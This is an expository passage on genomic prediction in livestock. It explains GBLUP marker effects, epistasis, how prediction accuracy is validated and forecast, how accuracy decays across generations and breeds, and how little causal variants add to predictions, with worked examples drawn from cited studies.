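Kinship also helps to explain the previous section's finding that GBLUP was about equally accurate with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 causal variants. Relatives resemble each other however many variants affect a trait. *Different models of genetic variation and their effect on genomic evaluation* reports that in the same simulations, pedigree BLUP, which uses no markers, had an accuracy of 0.46 or 0.47. GBLUP's accuracy was 0.56 to 0.59, so most of it was available from the family tree.

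### Why marker weights are not gene effects

The size of a marker's weight is not a reliable sign of whether an important gene is nearby, as a very small example shows.

Suppose two animals have codes of 1 and −1 at the only marker and records of +2 and −2, and the marker penalty λₘ is 2. The squared codes add up to 2, and the products of each animal's code and record add up to 4. The estimated effect is 4/(2 + 2) = 1, so the model predicts 1 for an animal with a code of 1.

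Now suppose the laboratory adds a second marker that is an exact copy of the first, so every animal has the same code at both. The penalty has to double to 4, because λₘ is λ multiplied by 2Σp(1−p), and that sum has doubled. The equations become

6a₁ + 2a₂ = 4
2a₁ + 6a₂ = 4

Both effects are 0.5, so the prediction for an animal with codes of 1 is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as before. With ten copies, each would have an effect of 0.1. GBLUP is unaffected because WW′ and its divisor grow by the same factor, which leaves G the same.

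The estimates would be 0.5 and 0.5 even if one marker were the causal variant and the other did nothing. Effects of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or even 3 and −2 would give each animal the same prediction as 0.5 and 0.5. Ridge regression gives equal effects because it penalises squared effects, and 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². More records would not change this split as long as the two markers always have the same code. If they later separated, an animal coded 1 at the causal variant and −1 at the other marker would get a prediction of 0, although it carries two copies of the favourable version.

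Real markers are rarely exact copies, but neighbours often come close. de los Campos, Sorensen and Gianola (2015), in *Genomic Heritability*, give a general definition of what a marker effect is:

β = Var(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, z) α

Here β is the list of marker effects, x contains an animal's marker codes, z contains its codes at the causal variants, and α is the list of causal effects. Only α describes how genes affect the trait, and the rest describes which variants tend to occur together in the population.

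With one marker and one causal variant, the formula reduces to the causal effect times a slope. If each copy of the causal variant adds 10 kg of milk, and each T at the marker goes with 0.6 extra copies of the causal variant on average, the T has an effect of 6 kg. In a population where the association was half as strong, the same T would have an effect of 3 kg. With many markers, each one's effect also depends on which other markers are on the chip, so adding a neighbouring marker can change it.

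If the markers included every causal variant, the formula would give the causal variants their true effects and every other marker an effect of zero. This holds for the whole population, but de los Campos and colleagues caution that estimates from a sample need not converge on those values.

Gianola illustrates the sample size problem with a model that has 5 million marker effects and 500 records. Each record supplies one equation, so the data can determine at most 500 distinct combinations of effects. The estimate for any single marker therefore depends on the analysis's prior assumptions. Gianola compares the effects to a pizza meant for 500 people but shared among 5 million.

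Geneticists often use "genetic architecture" for the number, position and size of the variants behind a trait. Gianola prefers "statistical architecture". In his view, a list of allele frequencies and marker effects explains a trait about as well as a list of the tons of bricks, steel and glass describes Zaha Hadid's airport in Beijing.

Gianola's argument has less force for large effects. A reasonably common variant with a large effect will stand out in almost any analysis, as he accepts, though he adds that breeders would notice it anyway. The argument also doesn't count against the predictions. In the copied-marker example, the data determine the sum of the two effects well, though not either effect separately, and a breeder needs only the sum.

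### Segments and clusters

The US dairy database now contains far more animals than the evaluation has markers, so the difficulty of finding individual effects must depend on how many pieces of the genome vary separately, as well as on the number of records.

Johnsson describes Michael Goddard's 2009 model, which treats the genome as a set of segments. Variants always occur together within a segment and have no association across segments. The effective number of segments, Mₑ, is 1 divided by the probability that two randomly chosen positions fall on the same segment. If that probability is 1 in 600, the genome behaves as if it were 600 small chromosomes that never exchange pieces.

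Mₑ depends on the length of the genome, L, and the effective population size, Nₑ. Nₑ is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would become inbred at the same rate. It is only about 100 for Holsteins, despite the millions of cows, because a few popular bulls father so many of them. L is about 30 morgans, where a morgan is a length of DNA that undergoes one exchange per generation on average. *Accuracy of genomic BLUP when considering a genomic relationship matrix* lists three formulas for Mₑ and their values for Holsteins.

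| Formula | Mₑ for Holsteins |
|---|---|
| 4NₑL | 12,000 |
| 2NₑL | 6,000 |
| 2NₑL / log(4NₑL) | 600 |

The formulas' estimates differ by a factor of 20, but all of them give far fewer segments than the 50,000 markers on a typical chip. This is why an ordinary chip works so well without the causal variants. It needs only one marker on each segment, because any others there nearly duplicate it. Two causal variants on the same segment are inherited together until an exchange separates them, so even perfect estimates would give only their net effect.

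The independent-segments model has problems as an account of how GBLUP works. Formulas that use Mₑ to forecast the accuracy of genomic prediction have done poorly on real data. If the segments were independent and roughly equal in size, halving the number of dimensions should halve the reliability. In the studies that the same paper reviews, doing so reduced reliability by less than 2%, and cutting the number to a third reduced it by less than 5%. The model also cannot explain how markers in the Habier simulations predicted the effects of variants on other chromosomes.

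The paper proposes that GBLUP works on clusters of segments instead. The analysis splits G into separate patterns of similarity among the animals, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the genomic variation the pattern accounts for. In simulated populations of 3,000 to 12,000 genotyped animals, fewer than 50 patterns accounted for half the variation.

The large patterns dominate because the prediction formula shrinks them least. For animals with records, GBLUP multiplies the part of the records that follows a pattern with eigenvalue d by d/(d + λ). In the worked example with animals A, B and C, the contrast between A and B has an eigenvalue of 4, so with a λ of 2 it keeps two thirds of its size. C forms its own pattern with an eigenvalue of 2, which keeps half. A pattern with a very small eigenvalue would almost disappear.

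When heritability is low, λ is large and the model keeps only the biggest patterns. In the simulation with 6,000 genotyped animals, accuracy stopped rising after about 130 patterns at a heritability of 0.1 and after about 1,500 at a heritability of 0.9. This explains why breeders get moderate accuracy from a small reference population but then need many more records for each further gain.

It is less clear what the clusters are biologically. Johnsson asks whether they consist of neighbouring variants or extend over several chromosomes, and how they change under selection. At least some probably reflect families, since a pattern that separates one bull's descendants from other cattle would involve markers on every chromosome. That would fit the finding that markers can predict a trait even from chromosomes without the causal genes. In either case, Johnsson calls the estimated marker effects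 "ephemeral", because they belong to combinations of variants that currently happen to occur together.

### Additive predictions from interacting genes

GBLUP adds up marker effects as if each worked independently, but genes work in networks, where the effect of one often depends on another. *Open problems in human trait genetics* separates biological epistasis, in which variants interact at the molecular level, from statistical epistasis, in which their combined effect in a population differs from the sum of their separate effects. A trait can have a lot of biological epistasis and very little statistical epistasis.

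An additive effect is the average difference that one extra copy of a variant makes across all the genetic backgrounds in the population. De los Campos and colleagues point out that this average exists however the genes work, and that whatever it misses goes into the residual.

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, analyse a pair of genes that affect a trait only through their interaction. Suppose, for example, that cows with genotype BBCC or bbcc give 200 kg of extra milk, cows with BBcc or bbCC give nothing extra, and all others give 100 kg extra. Whether B raises or lowers yield then depends entirely on the other gene. In a herd where 90% of the copies of that gene are C, most cows carry CC, with which B raises yield, and each B adds 80 kg on average. In a herd where only 10% are C, each B lowers yield by 80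 kg on average. At 50%, the average effect of B is zero, although the biology is the same in all three herds.

An additive model can therefore account for most of the genetic variation when one version of each gene is rare, and for none of it when both versions are equally common.

| Frequency of B and of C | Share of genetic variance that is additive |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
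| 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

If mutation and chance determine the frequencies of variants, population genetics predicts that most variants have one rare version. The additive share for this pair of genes is 92% when averaged over the frequencies expected in a population of 1,000.

Hill and colleagues also looked at 86 human traits in twins. Identical twins share all their DNA and non-identical twins share half on average, so if genetic effects add up, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between non-identical twins. The correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for non-identical twins. Shared upbringing could hide some interaction between genes by making non-identical twins more alike, but the effects of upbringing and interaction would have to cancel out almost exactly.

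Their theory has exceptions. In one model, any of 100 genes can perform the same function, so an animal is worse off only if all of them fail. The additive share is then practically zero for every distribution of frequencies they tried.

A good additive fit is also weak evidence that the genes act additively. In *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, Huang and Mackay (2016) changed the codes from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 2, as if one copy of a variant always had the same effect as two. This model captured most of the genetic variance even when they simulated purely additive genes. They then tried it on real data for human height, along with a model that paired markers at random and assumed that each pair interacted. Both explained at least as much of the variation as the additive model. If a good additive fit showed that genes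 act additively, these results would show that additive gene action hardly matters. Huang and Mackay reject both conclusions.

Because additive effects are averages, they hold only for the population in which breeders estimated them. Selection changes how common each variant is, which changes the genetic backgrounds in which the other variants act. The best weight for a marker can therefore change between generations even if the marker stays next to the same causal variant and that variant does what it did before.

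## How accurate are the predictions, and how far do they carry?

Genomic predictions are most accurate for the next generation of the population they were trained on. They are less accurate for later generations and much less accurate for other breeds, so no single figure describes a model's accuracy. Breeders need the figure for the animals they are choosing between, which usually have no performance records of their own yet.

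### Checking predictions against records

Nobody observes true breeding values, so researchers hide some animals' records from the model, predict those animals' breeding values, and compare the predictions with the hidden records.

Random cross-validation withholds records at random and tests how well the model predicts them. *Genomic Prediction for Tuberculosis Resistance in Dairy Cattle*, for example, divides the animals into five groups, predicts each group from the other four, and repeats the procedure six times. This makes good use of a small data set, but it usually overstates the accuracy breeders will get. A random split leaves mothers, daughters and half-sisters in both the training and test groups, and close relatives make prediction easier. A breeder choosing between calves has fewer such relatives to draw on, because the calves have no daughters with records yet.

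A stricter test is to hide the records of the youngest animals and predict them using data from older animals. Hollifield (2021), in *Persistence of Genomic Estimated Breeding Values and Impact of Missing Records*, recommends this kind of split because it resembles a real sequence of evaluations, in which young animals have been DNA tested but have no records.

In either test, the correlation between predictions and records is lower than the accuracy, because a record also reflects feed, weather and luck. If those influences are unrelated to the prediction, then

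correlation with records = accuracy × √h²

where h² is the heritability. Researchers therefore divide the correlation by √h². At a heritability of 0.36, a correlation of 0.30 implies an accuracy of 0.30/0.6 = 0.50.

The division also magnifies chance errors. Wolc, Arango and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, tested predictions on about 306 laying hens per generation. A correlation from 306 animals has a standard error of about 0.06. The division raises this to 0.1 at a heritability of 0.36 and to about 0.25 at a heritability of 0.05, which is too large for the test to be much use.

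Bulls have no milk records, so researchers compare each bull's prediction with his daughters' performance. Averaging over many daughters removes much of the noise, which makes results for bulls and cows hard to compare. In *Exploiting biological priors and sequence variants enhances QTL discovery and genomic prediction*, predictions of milk, fat and protein yield from one training set correlated at 0.57 to 0.66 with the performance of Red Holstein bulls' daughters, but only at 0.20 to 0.35 with that of Australian Red cows. Some of that gap comes from the cows' noisier records, and the rest may reflect worse predictions.

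Hollifield's pig study used a different method, which Legarra and Reverter proposed in 2018. It runs the evaluation twice, first without the recent records and then with them. If the model is well calibrated, the covariance between the two sets of predictions is the genetic variance multiplied by the squared accuracy of the first set. The method avoids dividing by a small heritability. However, both sets come from the same model, so comparing them can miss an error that affects both.

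Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. If a model doubled every prediction, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same, but buyers would expect twice the improvement they were going to get. Researchers check the size by regressing the later values on the earlier predictions. A slope of 1 means predicted differences between animals are right on average. With a slope of 0.66, an animal predicted to be 100 kg above average turns out to be 66 kg above it, and breeders call the predictions inflated. Inflation does the most harm when a breeder compares young animals with older ones that have recorded offspring, because it exaggerates the merit of the best young ones.

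### Forecasting accuracy

Breeders also want to know how accurate a model will be before they pay for the records. The usual formula is

r = √(Nh² / (Nh² + Mₑ))

where r is the accuracy, N is the number of records and Mₑ is the effective number of genome segments. With a heritability of 0.3 and 1,000 segments, 1,000 records give an accuracy of √(300/1,300) = 0.48, and 10,000 records give √(3,000/4,000) = 0.87. Another 90,000 records would raise it only to 0.98.

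Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams introduced the formula in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach* (2008). They were interested in human disease and counted independent positions in the genome. The version with Mₑ followed in 2010.

To derive the formula, they set the trait's variance to 1, so its genetic variance is h². The estimated effect of each segment is its true effect plus a random error, and each segment's error adds about 1/N to the variance of the predictions. Across Mₑ segments, the total variance of the predictions is therefore h² + Mₑ/N, of which only h² comes from the true effects. The accuracy is the square root of that share, h²/(h² + Mₑ/N), and multiplying the top and bottom by N gives the formula.

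The formula gives an accuracy of 0.71, which accounts for half the genetic variance, when N = Mₑ/h². With 1,000 segments, that takes about 3,300 records at a heritability of 0.3 and 20,000 at 0.05. More reliable records reduce the number needed. When a bull's conventional breeding value serves as his record, its reliability can replace h² in the formula, according to *A Function Accounting for Training Set Size and Marker Density*. A thousand bulls with a reliability of 0.85 would give an accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.48 for a thousand cows with one record each at a heritability of 0.3.

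The formula assumes that the individuals are unrelated, the segments are independent, and the people or animals to be predicted come from the same population as the training data. Daetwyler and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. They also assume that the analyst estimates each effect separately, which works badly when most markers have no effect. With 10,000 records, a heritability of 0.1 and 1,000 positions that all affect the trait, the accuracy is 0.71. If those positions are among 100,000 markers, it falls to 0.10. GBLUP estimates all the effects together, so breeders put the number of segments into the formula instead of the number of markers.

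The number of segments is poorly known. The previous section gave three estimates for Holsteins: 600, 6,000 and 12,000. With 10,000 records and a heritability of 0.3, they imply accuracies of 0.91, 0.58 and 0.45. *Predictive performance of genomic selection methods for carcass traits* compares forecasts from the lowest and middle versions of the estimate with results from Hanwoo beef cattle. The measured accuracies fell between the two forecasts.

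Expected accuracies can also be right on average but wrong for particular traits. *Accuracy of genomic predictions in Bos indicus (Nellore) cattle* reports expected accuracies for 15 traits that averaged 0.49 and varied little between traits. The measured accuracies had a similar average, but those for body conformation at weaning and for navel traits were at least 50% lower than expected.

Dekkers, Su and Cheng (2021), in *Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions*, recommend working backwards: a breeding programme should estimate its Mₑ from accuracies it has already measured, then use that value to plan for other traits and larger data sets. They also treat the information from the pedigree separately from the extra information in the markers, such as which stretches of DNA each of two full sisters inherited. If these have accuracies r_A and r_D, and their errors are independent,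 the combined accuracy r_G is given by

r_G² = (r_A² + r_D² − 2r_A²r_D²) / (1 − r_A²r_D²)

Two sources with accuracies of 0.5 each give a combined accuracy of 0.63. Keeping them separate helps because their accuracies fall at different rates as the candidates become more distant from the reference population.

### Accuracy and genetic gain in practice

Genomic predictions for young Holstein bulls are among the most accurate in farming, at about 0.81 by the AHDB figures in the first section. In Hollifield's pigs, predictions for the first generation after training had an average accuracy of 0.69 for a growth trait and 0.46 for a fitness trait related to prolificacy. Accuracy was 0.43 for the hens, where Wolc and colleagues began with only 777 genotyped birds.

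Predictions with these accuracies can speed up breeding even when they are less accurate than the method they replace. The standard equation for genetic gain is

gain per year = i × r × σ_g / L

where i measures how strictly breeders select, r is the accuracy, σ_g is the standard deviation of breeding values, and L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Within nine years of the US adopting genomic selection, the interval for sires had fallen from seven years to less than 2.5, according to a review of the American experience in *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*. By AHDB's figures, choosing a bull before he has milking daughters reduces the accuracy from 0.92 to 0.81. If nothing else changed, the annual gain from choosing sires would be (0.81/0.92) × (7/2.5), or about 2.5 times what it was. The gain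 for the whole population would rise less, because breeders select cows too.

In *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) measured the change in French dairy bulls born between 2005 and 2015. The last column here divides the new annual gain by the reduction in the generation interval to show how the gain per generation changed.

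| Breed | Rise in annual gain | Generation interval shorter by a factor of | Gain per generation, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 50% | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| Normande | 71% | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| Holstein | 33% | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Each generation made less progress than before, but generations became so much shorter that annual gain still rose. In the US, annual progress in net merit roughly doubled, as described in the first section. Viana, da Silva and Lopes (2025), in *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, put the increase at 50–100% for most dairy cattle traits and higher for some with low heritability. The French figures, like the US ones, include the effects of any other improvements in breeding over the same years.

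As breeders turned to young bulls, progeny testing declined. Breeders now often choose bulls whose fathers were also chosen before they had milking daughters, so the predictions have to work for animals more generations removed from those with records.

### Later generations

Early simulations suggested that genomic predictions would easily stay accurate for several generations. In the 2001 study by Meuwissen and colleagues, accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations without new records. Some breeders hoped to train a model once and stop recording traits that were expensive to measure. But the simulated animals were not under selection, and a few genes with large effects explained most of the variation.

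Wolc and colleagues tested how accurate genomic predictions remain over generations in a commercial line of brown-egg hens, using 16 traits and 23,356 markers. They trained models on the early generations and used them to predict five later ones. The accuracy was 0.43 in the first of these and 0.33 in the second, a fall of 23%. A pedigree prediction should lose about 29% of its accuracy per generation, because each generation halves an animal's relationship to its ancestors and accuracy falls with the square root of the relationship. For some traits, the pedigree predictions were practically useless after more than three generations.

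The accuracy of the genomic predictions fell most in the first generation without new records, probably because they lost the information from close kinship, and then declined more slowly. After five generations, GBLUP still averaged an accuracy of 0.43 for the four traits that seemed to depend on the fewest markers and 0.24 for the four that seemed to depend on the most. BayesCπ, a Bayesian method, averaged 0.52 and 0.23 respectively. Wolc and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the methods' accuracy lasted, although earlier simulations had favoured Bayesian methods for long-term prediction.

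Hollifield had a much larger data set, with about 160,000 records of growth and 28,000 of fitness from pigs at one breeding company. The heritabilities were 0.21 and 0.06. These are the results for a model trained on the first four generations:

| Trait | Accuracy in generation 5 | Accuracy in generation 9 | Slope in generation 5 | Slope in generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
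| Fitness | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

By generation 9, the fitness predictions were both inaccurate and inflated. A pig predicted to be 10 units above average was only about 2 units above it.

Viana and colleagues summarise Hollifield's results as losses in accuracy of 19% for growth and 41% for fitness over nine generations. These percentages are Hollifield's average falls in accuracy (0.13 and 0.19) divided by the starting accuracies (0.69 and 0.46). But the models used data up to generation 4, 5, 6 or 7, so generation 9 was only two to five generations after training. Accuracy therefore fell faster than the summary suggests. For the model in the table, it fell by 24% for growth and 52% for fitness in four generations.

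Hollifield attributes the better result for growth to its higher heritability and larger number of records, which let the model estimate the effects of most genome segments well. The company had also selected more strongly for growth, which should have made accuracy fall faster for that trait, so good data may help more than the table shows. However, the later generations descended from animals that had already passed selection, which makes the remaining differences between animals harder to predict and may exaggerate the decline for both traits.

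There is even more data on Holsteins. Hollifield cites a 2010 study in which predictions of production traits two generations ahead had 90% of the reliability of those one generation ahead, so accuracy fell by only about 5%.

Accuracy can decline even without selection. In *Effect of Genetic Architecture and Partitioning of Training Population on GEBVs*, Dutta, Wilmot and colleagues (2026) simulated ten generations of randomly mating animals and predicted breeding values in the tenth from generations 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Each training set had 3,000 animals, and the more recent sets gave more accurate predictions. The estimated marker effects differed more between training sets than the predicted breeding values did, as expected if many combinations of marker effects can give similar totals.

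### Other breeds and other ancestries

Predictions carry over poorly between breeds, which may have been separated for many generations. Legarra, Garcia-Baccino and colleagues (2021), in *The correlation of substitution effects across populations and generations*, describe livestock predictions as very good within populations but "mediocre (at best)" across them, even with sophisticated methods. Adding more markers or biological information has improved the results only slightly.

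Human geneticists have studied the same problem in more detail. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* examines scores for 52 health-related, behavioural and social traits, trained on people of European ancestry. The scores' predictive power was 51% of the European level in people of South Asian ancestry, 37% in those of East Asian ancestry and 24% in those of African ancestry. Scores for behavioural and social traits carried over less well than scores for more directly biological traits.

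Accuracy falls gradually with genetic distance, even within broad groups like these. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 people labelled white British in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They applied the scores to patients in Los Angeles and measured each patient's genetic distance from the training group. The correlation between distance and accuracy averaged −0.95. Among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. Accuracy in that most distant tenth was about the same as in the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients, so a person's ancestry label is a poor guide to how well a score will work for them.

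However, Ding and colleagues calculated the accuracy in that correlation from how uncertain the model should be about each person's genetic value, assuming that genetic effects are the same in everyone. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, measured the actual errors. They built scores for 15 traits from 336,923 people in the UK Biobank and compared the predictions with the measured traits of 69,500 others. Genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual squared errors for height. For most of the traits, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of the variation than genetic distance did, but still less than 1%.

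The 0.51% figure is compatible with the average decline, which Wang and colleagues also found for height when they compared groups of people. Suppose a score explains 40% of the variation in a trait in one group and 10% in another of the same size, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The average squared error is then 0.6 of the trait's variance in the first group and 0.9 in the second. But squared errors vary so much from person to person that group membership would explain only about 2% of their variation. Distance can therefore have a large effect on a score's average usefulness but barely help predict the size of its error for one person.

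Their results for other traits are stronger evidence against a steady decline in accuracy. Accuracy for weight and body fat was highest at intermediate distances. For white blood cell counts, it dropped almost to zero even at short distances, possibly because natural selection on the immune system changes which variants affect them. When they re-estimated the marker effects in people fairly close to the training group, the effects of 31.7% of the markers for lymphocyte count (one type of white blood cell) changed sign, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability.

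How far predictions carry can also depend on the measure of success. As distance increased, the score for type 2 diabetes identified a larger share of the people who had the disease, while the share of its positive predictions that were correct stayed roughly constant at medium and long distances.

### Why the effects change

Part of the loss comes from differences between populations in linkage disequilibrium and in how common the variants are. Daetwyler and colleagues give the example of a rare variant with a large effect. A model estimates its effect poorly because few people in the training data carry it. The error hardly matters while the variant stays rare, but it affects many predictions in a population where the variant is common.

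Together, these two causes explain 70–80% of the loss for traits like body mass index when European scores are applied to people of African ancestry, according to Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*. In the study of 52 traits, they explain 82% of the loss for African ancestry, but only 34% for East Asian and 25% for South Asian ancestry. Most of the loss in those last two groups must have other causes, possibly including differences in people's environments.

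Another is that the average effect of the causal variant itself changes, as it did in the previous section's example of two interacting genes. This can also happen with a single gene. Suppose a cow with one or two copies of a favourable variant gives 200 kg more milk than a cow with none. An extra copy helps only if the cow's other copy is unfavourable. If 10% of the copies in the herd are favourable, the other copy is unfavourable 90% of the time, so the average effect of an extra copy is 180 kg. The effect falls to 100 kg if 50% are favourable, and to 20 kg if 90% are. Selection for the variant makes it more common and so reduces the weight it should have in the next prediction.

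Legarra and colleagues cite a well-known variant of the cattle gene DGAT1 that reduces milk yield by 611 kg in Montbéliardes, 351 kg in Holsteins and 142 kg in Normandes. Some of the difference between breeds may come from how farmers keep them, but Legarra and colleagues think interactions with other genes are also a plausible cause.

They then derived a formula for how similar the effects of causal variants are in two populations. It does not require knowing which genes interact. If dominance (the kind of effect in the 200 kg example) is small enough to ignore, the correlation between the two sets of effects is about

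√(σ²_A / (σ²_A + 8σ²_AA × F/(1 − F)))

Here σ²_A is the additive genetic variance, σ²_AA is the variance from interactions between pairs of genes, and F, usually written F_ST, measures how far the populations' variant frequencies have diverged. F is 0.06 for Jerseys and Holsteins. Legarra and colleagues used estimates for milk yield in which σ²_A is 20% of the total variance and σ²_AA is 15%, which gives a correlation of 0.85. Including dominance lowers it to between 0.82 and 0.84.

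By this estimate, a breeder who knew every causal variant and its exact effect in Holsteins would predict the breeding values of Jerseys with an accuracy of only about 0.85. The true limit may be higher, because the variance estimates are rough and the one for interactions is larger than geneticists usually expect. But measured genetic correlations between breeds are mostly lower, between 0.3 and 0.8. Legarra and colleagues attribute the difference to genes having different effects in different environments.

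The same theory predicts much slower change within a breed. With inbreeding rising by 1% per generation, the correlation between old and new effects is at least 0.97 after one generation. After ten, it is 0.78 to 0.87 in cattle and 0.93 to 0.96 in pigs. The change over one generation is too small to explain why the hens' predictions lost 23% of their accuracy in that time. Lost kinship and weaker linkage disequilibrium are more likely causes. Over ten generations, the effects would change enough to matter even for a model that contained all the causal variants. Legarra and colleagues conclude that breeders would still have to keep collecting records and re-estimating the effects.

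### Retraining

Retraining means adding new animals and records to the reference population and estimating the effects again. It deals with all these causes of decline, so breeders do not need to know which one is responsible. When Wolc and colleagues added the most recent generation of hens to the training data, the accuracy for the next generation was 0.49, compared with 0.33 for the old model. They recommend retraining in every generation. Some of that improvement came from more data, but the simulation by Dutta and colleagues shows that recent records are better even when the number of animals is the same.

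The benefit of retraining depends on the population. Viana and colleagues simulated seven rounds of selection for feed efficiency in broiler chickens. They compared a model trained once, on the original parents, with one updated each generation with records from 20% of the birds. Without the updates, total genetic gain was 8.9% lower in a population with strong linkage disequilibrium and 55% lower in one with weak linkage disequilibrium. Recording 10% of the birds instead of 20% reduced the gain by only 1.6%.

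A breeding programme that regularly retrains its prediction model can record far fewer animals than a traditional one. In *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015) simulated a programme that doubled the annual genetic gain by halving the generation interval. It recorded 82% fewer birds a year without increasing the annual rate of inbreeding.

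Breeders can eventually drop old records. In Hollifield's study of pigs, the latest two or three generations of data gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole history. But the new records must come from animals closely related to the candidates, and these are hard to get for small breeds and for traits that are expensive to measure. A breed with few records of its own cannot make up for the shortage just by retraining on more Holsteins.

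## Does knowing the causal variants improve the predictions?

Knowing the causal variants improves genomic predictions much less than breeders once expected. In cattle, the gain is usually a few percent. Ordinary markers already carry most of the same information, and a model also needs a rough estimate of the size of each variant's effect.

In his 2023 review, Johnsson quotes two forecasts of how whole-genome sequence data would change genomic selection and finds that neither has come true. In 2010 Meuwissen and Goddard simulated predictions from sequence data and wrote that they could "revolutionize genomic selection in livestock". Three years later Hickey expected a new kind of genomic selection within five years, with sequence data on potentially millions of animals. Their optimism was reasonable, because sequencing the whole genome finds millions of variants instead of a chip's 50,000,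 including many of the causal ones. A model that used causal variants directly would not depend on linkage disequilibrium, so it should stay accurate as chromosomes exchange pieces and should work in a breed where different markers accompany the same causal variant.

### What sequence data added

Sequencing every animal is too expensive, so researchers sequence a few hundred and use them to fill in the missing positions of animals that have only a chip genotype, a process called imputation. Several studies then gave the model all the millions of variants at once and found little or no benefit. In some cases the predictions got worse because so many non-causal variants made the effects harder to estimate, which Raymond and colleagues (2018) called a "dilution effect".

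Researchers did better when they picked out a small set of promising variants and added it to the chip. They usually chose the set with a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests variants one at a time for an association with the trait. Johnsson reports that adding about 1,600 such variants raised accuracy by a few percentage points in one cattle study. In US dairy cattle the average gain was 2.7 percentage points of reliability, and in Australian sheep it was 8–10 points of accuracy. In pigs the average gain was 2.5 points, but it varied between lines and traits. Two analyses of the same Holstein data found no benefit. Gains in prediction across breeds, where researchers had hoped for the most improvement, were also small and inconsistent.

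Poor data could explain why the gains are small. Imputation introduces errors, and standard sequencing misses many structural variants, such as long deletions and duplications. Johnsson thinks structural variants probably affect more of a farm animal's DNA than single-letter differences do. However, when Chen and colleagues (2021) imputed structural variants in dairy cattle, the variants explained up to 8% of the genetic variance in some traits but did not noticeably improve the predictions. The gains are also small in simulated data, which contain no such errors. MacLeod and colleagues (2014) simulated a population with a history like that of cattle and found very little benefit from sequence data, even with the causal variants included.

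Johnsson's explanation is that a chip already tracks most of the independent segments in a farm animal's genome.

### What happens when every causal variant is known

A simulation can test the best possible case, in which the researcher knows every causal variant. In *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction*, Yang, Calus and colleagues (2025) simulated a livestock population under selection, with about 55,000 markers and a trait heritability of 0.25. They trained each model on 12,500 animals and predicted the breeding values of 500 animals from the next generation. GBLUP had an accuracy of 0.76 with markers alone. Adding all of the roughly 5,200 causal variants raised it by less than 0.01.

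A rough calculation shows why. If a variant could be separated from its neighbours, the model would keep this share of its effect after shrinkage:

n / (n + λ/s)

Here n is the number of records, λ is the ratio of residual to genetic variance, and s is the share of the genetic variance that the model assigns to the variant in advance. In this simulation n is 12,500 and λ is 3. GBLUP spreads the genetic variance evenly over about 60,000 variants, so λ/s is 180,000 and the model keeps only 6% of each effect. But the nine largest causal variants each explain about 0.6% of the genetic variance. With s set to 0.006 for these variants, λ/s falls to 500 and the model keeps 96% of each effect. GBLUP can't give them this larger share because it treats causal variants like any other marker, so most of their effect remains spread over the neighbours.

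Yang and colleagues then gave the causal variants their own term, with a separate similarity matrix and variance. They added the variants in order of importance. Accuracy rose to 0.83 when the included variants explained 80% of the genetic variance, but fell back to 0.80 once all of them were added.

The same formula helps to explain the fall. About 3,800 of the causal variants explain 99% of the genetic variance, and the other 1,400 explain the remaining 1%. The new term still assumes that all its variants matter equally. If that term accounts for nearly all the genetic variance, adding the last 1,400 variants reduces the share of each effect that the model keeps from 52% to 45%. Shrinking the large effects this way loses more accuracy than the tiny effects add. When Yang and colleagues weighted each causal variant by the variance it actually explained, the fall disappeared and accuracy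 kept rising until all the causal variants were included.

Fragomeni, Lourenco and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporation of causative quantitative trait nucleotides in single-step GBLUP*, measured how much the weights affect the predictions. They simulated 60,000 markers and 75,000 records of a trait with 100 causal variants, and predicted the breeding values of 5,000 young animals.

| Information in the model | Accuracy |
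|---|---|
| Pedigree only | 0.32 |
| Markers | 0.49 |
| Markers and causal variants, equal weights | 0.53 |
| Markers and causal variants, weights estimated by GWAS | 0.63 |
| Markers and causal variants, true weights for the causal variants | 0.89 |
| Causal variants only, equal weights | 0.95–0.99 |

Knowing which variants were causal added 0.04 to the accuracy, and also knowing their true effects added another 0.36. The second gain is not a realistic target, because a breeder who knew the exact effect of every causal variant could add up the effects instead of predicting. Weights estimated from the data gave an accuracy of 0.63, and their benefit halved when the trait had 1,000 causal variants. Researchers also disagree about whether weighting helps. Johnsson cites a 2022 simulation by Jang and colleagues that found no benefit.

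In the last row of the table, the model predicted almost perfectly without any weights, which seems to contradict the other rows. It could do so because Fragomeni and colleagues gave it all the causal variants and no other markers. 75,000 records are plenty for estimating only 100 effects, and there were no neighbouring markers to share those effects. Even with 1,000 causal variants, the accuracy was above 0.9. But breeders have only a partial list of causal variants for any real trait, so they have to keep the ordinary markers as stand-ins for the missing ones.

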